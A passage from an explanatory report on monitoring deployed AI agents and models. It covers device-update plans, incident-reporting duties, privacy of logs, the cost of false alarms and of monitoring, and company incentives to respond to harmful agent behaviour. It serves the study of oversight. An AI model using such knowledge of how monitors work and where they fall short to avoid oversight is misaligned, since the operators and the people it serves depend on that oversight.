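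Such a plan could speed up the response to an alarm, for instance by letting the manufacturer retrain a model on data from new patients. It may also describe monitoring that would prompt an update. But its main purpose is to permit changes to the device, and it doesn't take effect when only the device's surroundings change. Separate US rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days of learning of them. That duty begins only when the manufacturer learns of an event, so it doesn't ensure that anyone notices a gradual decline in accuracy.

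### Privacy, fatigue, cost and incentives

Monitoring can expose private conversations. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and details of activity could identify a user even if the log contains no name. A company can limit the exposure by checking a random sample of conversations and deleting the text once staff have labelled it. Fingerprints of a tool's code contain no customer data. But the company still needs some record of who was affected so that it can warn them after a leak.

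False alarms wear staff out, and a company with 100 agents like the one in the example would get about two a week. If it stopped an agent for eight hours each time, the lost work would cost $400,000 a year, compared with $120,000 if it narrowed the agent's permissions instead. A company with a cheaper first response can therefore use more sensitive monitors, provided it has enough staff to investigate the alarms.

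Monitoring can be expensive. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Partnership on AI warns that it could cost about as much as running the agents. Whether monitoring is worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the example, ending a harmful change one week sooner would save $756,000, or about $189,000 a year on average. For an agent that only summarises news articles, the saving might be close to zero.

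Incentives are harder to fix, because the company that pays for a response may not bear the harm. If it bore only a tenth of the harm in the example, letting the agent continue would cost it $90 an hour, while narrowing the agent's permissions would cost it $159. The cheaper choice for the company would raise the total expected cost to everyone from $240 an hour to $900.

Participants in the NIST workshops also pointed to a lack of incentives to report incidents, and disclosing them can expose a company to lawsuits. Requiring companies to report known incidents could even discourage them from looking for more. A duty to monitor, like the one in Article 72, avoids some of this problem because it applies before anyone has found harm.
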